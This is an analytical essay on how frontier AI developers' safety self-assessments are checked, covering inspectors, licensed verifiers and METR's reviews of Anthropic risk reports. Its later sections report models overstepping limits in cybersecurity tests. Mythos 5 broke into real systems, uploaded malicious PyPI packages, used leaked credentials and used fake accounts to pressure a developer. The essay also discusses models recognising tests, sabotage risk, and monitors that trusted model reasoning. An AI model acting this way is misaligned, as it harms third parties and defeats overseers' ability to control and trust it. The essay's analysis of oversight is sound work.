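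Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model in the Arena ranking to test whether multiple entries help a developer. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the difference was probably chance, but four other models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have climbed several places without improving its model. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and the Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe they are.

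A developer running a standard safety test in private could do the same thing with less risk of discovery. To prevent this, the standard would have to require the developer to publish every run, and someone outside the company would have to check that none was missing. Common standards are therefore necessary for a fair comparison, but an outsider still has to enforce them.

### What a "safe" verdict is worth

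A developer can sell its model if it finds the model safe, but has to delay the release and pay for more work if it finds the model unsafe. This incentive can bias its safety testing even if no one lies. Testers may spend weeks investigating a result that suggests the model is unsafe but accept a reassuring one the same afternoon, so they miss more unsafe models.

Another example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two assessors each evaluate 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. Both call 95% of the safe models safe, but the careful assessor misses 20% of the unsafe models and the lenient one misses 80%.

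| | Careful assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models it calls safe | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe models it calls safe | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a model is unsafe after a "safe" verdict | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Chance that a model is unsafe after an "unsafe" verdict | 64% | 31% |

Before the test, a buyer should put the risk at 10%. A "safe" verdict from the careful assessor cuts it to about 2.3% (20 out of 875), while one from the lenient assessor cuts it only to about 8.6% (80 out of 935). Both reports give the same verdict, so a buyer who doesn't know how often each developer misses unsafe models can't tell which one deserves more trust.

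The calculation is the same whatever the reason unsafe models are missed. An honest developer with weak tests could miss 80% of them, and so could an outside assessor. The outside assessor therefore improves on self-assessment only if it misses fewer unsafe models, or at least applies the same tests to every developer, so that the verdicts are roughly comparable.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides in tests of realistic size. One widely used safety test has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model would respond harmfully to 1% of these prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. If a model gives no harmful responses in the test, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of about 14, so a 10% risk would drop to 0.8%. If harmful responses were ten times rarer in both kinds of model, the same result would reduce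 a 10% risk only to about 7.9%. Kaur works for a security company with an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the mathematics.

A developer that chooses its own tests also chooses how much a clean result can prove. A test that is better at distinguishing unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide much more evidence than a larger test. Kaur considers a procedure that would draw harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the unsafe model responded harmfully to one ordinary prompt in a thousand, a clean result from this procedure would be as informative as a clean result from about 4,400 ordinary prompts. A procedure that succeeded equally often against both kinds of model would provide no evidence, however high its success rate.

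### Whether reputation keeps developers honest

A developer caught hiding bad results would lose the trust of customers and governments, which gives it a reason to report accurately. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests strengthening that incentive by requiring the model card, a developer's published summary of a model, to agree with the developer's usage rules and licence. This would make it harder to leave things out selectively. The paper still recommends outside audits as a supplement, since a developer's documents could be consistent with each other but all wrong.

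Concern for their reputation can also discourage developers from reporting at all. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said developers often run only the evaluations that help sell the product or that regulation requires.

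The same researchers compared 186 reports that developers had published with their models against later sources, most of them from outsiders. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the sources. They searched for outsiders who had published an evaluation on the topic, but counted a developer's report even if it never mentioned the topic. They also studied subjects such as bias and pollution, not catastrophic risks, and scored reports for detail, not accuracy. The interviews are therefore more useful here than the averages.

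Reputation works badly as an incentive when readers can't compare results. In the example of the identical models, the developer that tried twenty times was more thorough but would have had worse headlines, so it might try only once the next time.

### Letting rivals test one another

Mutual testing between competitors, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, avoids relying on a developer that gains from not finding faults in its own model, but it can introduce other biases. A competitor has the skill to test a frontier model and no wish to flatter it, but it gains from finding faults. Two companies that test each other regularly might also go easy on each other, each expecting the same in return, and readers would have to guess which bias had affected the results.

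The number of tests would also grow quickly. If seven developers each tested all the others, they would need 42 assessments for every round of new models, and would still have to agree on a common method.

Access is the bigger obstacle. A developer can buy its rival's public product, but it is unlikely to see an unreleased model or its training records. Competition law may also limit what the two companies can tell each other.

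The fourth premise is currently true of nearly everyone outside the company, not only rivals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. But a developer could safely show an evaluator with no competing product what it would never show a rival. Developers can therefore change the situation for outsiders who aren't rivals by giving them access, as some began to do in autumn 2026.

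### What a developer can judge for itself

A developer can make its model safer without comparing it with anyone else's. It can test the model, retrain it and run the same test again. When Anthropic reduced its model's rate of blackmail, it used the same measure before and after, so it didn't matter whether OpenAI would have counted blackmail differently. The neutrality argument doesn't count against this kind of work. The remaining doubt is whether the test measures the right thing, and that doubt would apply to a neutral evaluator's test too.

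Bad news from a developer is also more believable than good news. In the illustration with the two assessors, an "unsafe" verdict from even the lenient one raised the estimated risk from 10% to 31%. A developer with a product to sell probably raises fewer false alarms than that assessor, which would make its warnings more credible still. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, there was little reason to suspect the company of exaggerating to help sales, although some companies may like being known for powerful models.

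Outsiders need some facts that only the developer can provide. In their study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reliably establish how much computing power a company used or who labelled its data unless the company tells them. Auditors would also depend on internal records, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want audits to complement internal safety work.

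A developer sometimes defends its own decisions by comparing itself with others. For example, it might argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors already sell models that are just as capable and less well protected. That may be true, but someone else would need to confirm it, because the developer chose the tests, benefits from that conclusion and doesn't have full information about its competitors.

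## The case for public authority over both developers and evaluators

Developers can withdraw the access they voluntarily give evaluators. Some critics conclude that evaluators need legal powers that developers can't take away, which only a government can grant. These critics also want someone other than the developers to decide which evaluators are qualified.

Gyges (2026) made this case bluntly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, subtitled "No.", days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators such as METR. Gyges complains that METR has close social and financial ties to Anthropic, is far too small for the job, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke.

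These complaints need different remedies. METR could reduce its ties by hiring people who don't share them and finding other funders, and it could address its size by growing. The ratio Gyges cites, of METR's roughly 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, proves little by itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps only about two resident inspectors at a power plant with hundreds of workers, but they can call in the agency's specialists, and the plant must by law report many of its own problems. METR has six people inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and only a small organisation to support them.

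The complaint that METR lacks legal authority would stand even if METR were much larger and had no ties to Anthropic. It seems the most important of Gyges's three complaints, because it is the only one METR can't fix by itself, though Gyges ranks it last and calls it "honestly, least". The ties would still matter if METR had legal powers, because those powers would be of little use if METR were reluctant to use them.

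METR can publish, and expelling it would embarrass Anthropic. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can make a company decide with full knowledge of the risks. (His remarks appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report.) Such influence works on a company that cares about its reputation and wants to know about its faults. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions.

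Developers can also weaken their voluntary promises. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is retreating from Sam Altman's September pledge, which the company didn't mention when it named its assessors.

Gyges suggests that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract would be firmer than a promise, and a long fixed term with a heavy penalty for ending it early would make the auditor harder to remove. But the two parties could still agree to change the contract, and the developers that most need checking would be the least likely to sign.

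### Inspectors with a legal right to be there

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Government examiners do work all year inside the largest American banks, with access to internal systems and staff. But Julie Andersen Hill, a bank supervision expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objects that examiners have far more power than embedded evaluators. They can tell a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth or force out its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. In 凤凰网科技's account, she says that if a developer picks its evaluators, limits what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

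American nuclear plants offer an even closer parallel on access. Federal rules require plants to give resident inspectors the same access as regular employees, and free office space. A plant may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also includes workspace and company equipment, but the legal position is quite different.

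| | Bank examiner | Resident nuclear inspector | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The banking regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
| Right of entry | Law | Federal rules for every licensed plant | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Rotation | Lead examiners at large national banks normally move after about five years | Normally at most seven years at one plant | No legal limit |
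| Sanctions available | Fines, limits on business, removal of managers, closure | Fines, shutdown orders, loss of the licence | Publication of findings |

The Commission used one of its strongest powers in 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room.

Inspectors are rotated because people who share an office for years tend to become friends. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at Berkeley, complains that METR has concentrated on Anthropic and OpenAI for years with hardly any duty to rotate. Rotation would also help because an inspector who had worked inside three AI companies could compare them. Developers would worry that inspectors might carry their secrets to competitors. Banks face the same problem, and American law addresses it by making it a crime for an examiner to leak what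 is in an examination report.

METR has more freedom to publish its conclusions than an American bank examiner does, although Anthropic may require some redactions. Bank regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could set off a run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports and can also shut down a plant, so it is probably a better model for AI oversight than bank regulators are, at least where the findings wouldn't help an attacker.

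Legal power wouldn't be enough without rules about how to use it. Hill points out that bank examiners work within a detailed legal framework, while nobody has yet defined what a frontier developer may not do, how much discretion an evaluator has, or what should follow a serious finding. Raji wants a body independent of the companies to decide who qualifies as an evaluator, what they may inspect and who must receive their findings. METR has been careful about the word "auditor". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

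### How Boeing came to certify Boeing aircraft

A government can have all these powers and still hand much of the work back to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so Congress allows it to authorise company employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw it.

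The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Late in development, Boeing let MCAS operate at low speeds and move part of the tail about four times as far as planned. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about this change. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

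An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The House transportation committee's harsher final report, in September 2020, described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on other safety questions.

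The FAA had the authority to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, and it grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash, although China and Europe had acted first. But it had delegated so much of the work that it no longer knew which questions to ask. An AI regulator that got all its information from developers, or from evaluators the developers had chosen, could easily end up in the same position. In December 2020, Congress changed the system to require FAA approval of the people manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf.

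### Examiners who knew and were too slow

The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had much better information, and the bank still collapsed in March 2023. In a review of its own supervision published the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but concluded that examiners hadn't appreciated how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and hadn't made the bank fix the problems they found quickly enough. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

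According to the review, the bank's own model showed that the bank was taking too much interest-rate risk. Managers then changed the model's assumptions, which improved the result without reducing the risk. This should sound familiar to anyone who has followed AI testing.

In 2022, Federal Reserve staff began preparing an agreement that would have required Silicon Valley Bank to fix its problems. They were still working on it more than seven months later, when customers withdrew over $40 billion in a day. An AI developer could train a model, use it internally and replace it in the time an agency takes to prepare such an agreement.

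Some staff told the review that policy changes in earlier years had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before criticising one. Regulators seem to have returned to this approach. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She fears those policies could hinder oversight of AI risks.

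A new AI agency could suffer from all of this, and it would also struggle to find staff. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees American company auditors, says that AI auditors would have to check the systems and their outputs as well as the development process, and that very few people can do this. Developers can pay those people far more than a government can. Private evaluators have the same difficulty, so the shortage is a weak argument for preferring them and a better one for starting with a small number of models.

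Political interference is harder to guard against. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, weeks after ordering the agency to speed up its licensing. A government that could block AI models might use that power against a company it disliked, or spare one it favoured. A private evaluator would be less exposed to political pressure but more exposed to pressure from the developer.

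Another objection is economic. The investor David Sacks says that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but Hill acknowledges that constant supervision is expensive and can favour large companies, which can absorb the cost, over small competitors. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to build such a model.

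The suspicion is stronger because Amodei himself wrote in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but they aren't an argument against having rules, since a company can profit from a policy that is also right.

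### Licensing private verifiers

Gyges thinks societies mostly limit self-regulation to entertainment, as with film ratings, where government control would threaten free speech. This overlooks some dangerous industries where private bodies do useful work alongside a public regulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants. But a plant that ignored the institute would still have to deal with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

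Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more formal partnership, which they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.) It would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides what regulation should achieve, for example a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, to develop ways of achieving this.
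3. Each AI company has to buy the services of one of them, and that regulator then supervises it directly.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators are meeting its goals, and can withdraw the licence of one that isn't.

The private regulators could pay well and change their methods quickly, while the government kept the legal authority. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar scheme in which "independent verification organisations" would certify AI systems or their developers. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, used the same basic idea, and its first draft offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits.

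Developers could shop for the most lenient verifier. In Hadfield and Clark's model, private regulators would all have to meet the government's standard for achieving public goals, so they would compete on things like cost and convenience instead. But a developer may find a verifier convenient because its methods are efficient or because it asks fewer questions, and the government has to be able to tell which.

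If accidents were frequent, the government could judge private regulators by their results. If one regulator's self-driving cars crashed twice as often as another's, the difference would soon show in the accident figures. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict regulator keeps the risk of a disaster at 0.1% a year and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lenient one, so a clean record would barely help the government tell them apart. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to save it from acquiring.

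Credit rating agencies show the danger of having evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating. The US government officially recognized the leading agencies. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Besides shopping for ratings, optimistic models and a rising housing market contributed to the inaccurate ratings.

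Verifiers of frontier AI might be under even more pressure than the rating agencies, because there are so few frontier developers. In a market with seven possible clients, a verifier that lost one for being too strict would struggle to replace it.

Amodei has moved towards a mixture of public and private checking. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or government-licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block a model's release or even its training inside the company. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh points out that they named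 no role for government and no means of enforcement.

If a public body assigned verifiers, developers would find it much harder to shop for lenient ones. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would depend less on the companies they assess. A pending Massachusetts provision would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026) warns in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the provision will lapse unless both chambers agree on it by 5 January. Under any such law, the government would still need its own testers to repeat a sample of the verifiers' work without warning. A verifier that expected those checks would have a reason to be strict even with a client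 it relied on for income.

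## How developers' own risk assessments fare when outsiders check them

There have been few outside checks of developers' risk assessments, mostly by METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and published its disagreements. METR's *Updates*, its list of publications, includes five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. For the other four, Anthropic supplied extra material, and each time METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. It was less satisfied with the evidence and, in one case, with what Anthropic had told the public.

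### Two reports on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low, but not fully negligible." Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that help bring about a later catastrophe. Two Anthropic colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. METR saw drafts of the report with and without the passages Anthropic wanted to keep private, and questioned staff in writing and in interviews. Anthropic's case relied partly on its new models' similarity to older ones, which the public couldn't check, but Anthropic told METR how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, had increased from one model to the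 next.

METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether some training methods might make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that some training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which the company tries hard to avoid because a model might learn to hide its reasoning.

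METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it didn't expect such a review to hold up against a developer that tried to game it.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was low, but had more doubts about the reasoning. It was concerned that the model might recognise when it was being tested, and that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour. METR could read five passages missing from the public text, and already had its own measurements, made for other purposes, of how long a software task the model could complete.

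### Right about the risk, but short of evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also considered whether a model could take over research and development, in AI or any other field. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Its evidence included a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6.

METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answer choices that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic also counted one person's missing answer as a negative one in its summary.

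METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, before it could do all of that research itself. Both the miscount and this omission made the risk look smaller.

One missing answer can matter in a small survey, though it would be trivial in a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 employees answer and none of them thinks the model could replace a researcher. Even if the 20 are a random sample of a large staff, as many as 14% of all employees could think so, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 "no" answers was really a blank, and that person would have said yes, the upper limit rises to about 22%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample, and the miscount adds to it.

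METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any key field. The lack of such reports is evidence only if the public has access to the model, so METR would have had much less reason to agree if Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 for internal use.

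METR also updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for the changes Anthropic planned to make. METR's verdict on the evidence was the same.

A risk report is meant to let people without the developer's experience of the model check its answer, so getting the answer right is not enough to defend Anthropic's report. It is a fair defence of the staff's judgment, since they use the model every day and may have known more than they managed to write down.

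### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this and added that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production systems.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the two conditions. Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI has to be a plausible cause. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in its investigation of Anthropic's research and was giving her own opinion.)

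METR read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up was below two. Brinsa (2026) compares the private and public versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

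In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best estimate is 1.9 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then be more likely right than wrong, but there would still be about a 37% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. A reader of the public version couldn't have known that.

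How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If Anthropic has to prove that it has crossed the threshold before anything follows, an estimate just below two is enough for it to carry on. But the conditions Cotra describes are worded as an early warning, since they only require Anthropic to "expect" the doubling and AI to be a "plausible" cause. A public statement that dropped the word "plausible" from the private one seems hard to reconcile with that wording.

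Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also revised this threshold since its previous report. Anthropic therefore set the threshold, estimated its own distance from it and decided how to describe the result.

By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had, based on a separate assessment in which METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions there matched his own. In under three months, the company's public position had moved most of the way to METR's. The August wording may still have been accurate at the time, because the research may have sped up since then.

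Anthropic also corrected some of its earlier ratings in the August report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively worsened a rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its filters that it hadn't noticed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but for most of a year its reassurances had depended partly on a flawed safeguard.

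Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of the report's core threats, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough. Two weeks before the report came out, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. METR reviewed the report twice, each time checking whether a single section held up, a method that works well for finding weak arguments but poorly for finding subjects the developer has left out. Mowshowitz also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but hadn't done so.

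### Anthropic's two accounts of the same break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic had been testing how well Claude could hack. In each exercise, Claude had to find secret information on a target machine and was told it had no internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside partner, was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Claude broke into real systems.

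Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. On that reading, the main problem was the test environment rather than the model.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It instead attributed the behaviour to two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a task.

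In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, a public site where most users of the programming language Python get their software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

Researchers tested whether the model had really believed it was in a simulation by restarting it from points in the middle of the incident and changing the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the original outputs, one at a time and without the history, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

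The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one. It was much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased research model treated what it saw as a replica of the entire internet, then corrected its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

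Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Automated safeguards can fail in the same way. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted that reasoning. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release had given no warning. It had never run a test that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

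Anthropic also missed an incident in its first account. It had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered these tests in August while compiling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Staff found the missing transcripts before METR had examined them, so preparing for an outside review was enough to expose the gap. A second internal search might also have exposed it, but Anthropic had already published its results without doing one.

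This is the best example so far of a developer publishing against its own interest. Anthropic replaced an explanation that mostly blamed the test setup with one that blamed its product. As with other bad news from a developer, there is little reason to suspect exaggeration. But Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent by then, because it had told the affected organisations and OpenAI's disclosure had already put the subject in the news. Anthropic also uses the incidents to argue for a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

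The reassuring parts of the assessment need more outside checking than the admissions. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and newer models are better. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company is cautious about this result because, in its replication of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

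The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile found similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of the institute's 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic had found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, so anyone relying only on that assessment would have had a milder picture of what the model might do to people.

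Outside testers can cause accidents as well as find them. The institute was not especially cautious in this case, since it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice in such tests at the time. Anthropic's four incidents took place in an environment built by another outsider.

On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses of the institute's tests. Both considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, which Anthropic had already suggested in September and which would mean the models have become safer. The other is that newer models are better at recognising a test, which would make the tests less useful and mean the models might behave as badly as before when the stakes are real. Both explanations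 fit a lower rate of misbehaviour, so a developer that published only the rate could easily leave readers believing the more reassuring one.

METR's own inquiry into the four incidents could help settle some of this. Anthropic announced plans for an independent review with METR on 31 August, and said in September that they had signed an agreement. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts outside the period of the incidents. Employees could share confidential information with the investigators. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no findings from the inquiry.

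### What people inside the companies report

Staff can know things that never reach a risk report. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

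Robinson's departure is the more relevant of the two because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. If the person responsible for a company's self-assessments thinks its culture is broken, readers have reason to be more sceptical of those assessments, though they still can't tell which claims to doubt. METR's complaint about the miscounted survey was much narrower, and anyone with the survey data could check it.

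People who resign in protest are also an unusual sample of the staff, but those who stay aren't necessarily reassured. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was an internal reviewer of the 2025 sabotage report, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He considers current models low-risk, so his view is consistent with the company's risk reports, which cover current models. But few people would guess his longer-term estimate from a rating of "low".

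On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who works at neither company, argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety-minded staff should quit. His appeal is not first-hand evidence of what happens inside the companies. If many people followed his advice, internal assessments would probably get worse, because the people most likely to object would be gone. Some of them could join external evaluators, which need staff.

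Alan Chan and Sam Manning, outside researchers at the think tank GovAI, recently wrote a paper with senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan told journalists that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards were missing. He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but didn't name one. He also suspected that the tests developers publish before a release don't reflect how they have actually used the model.

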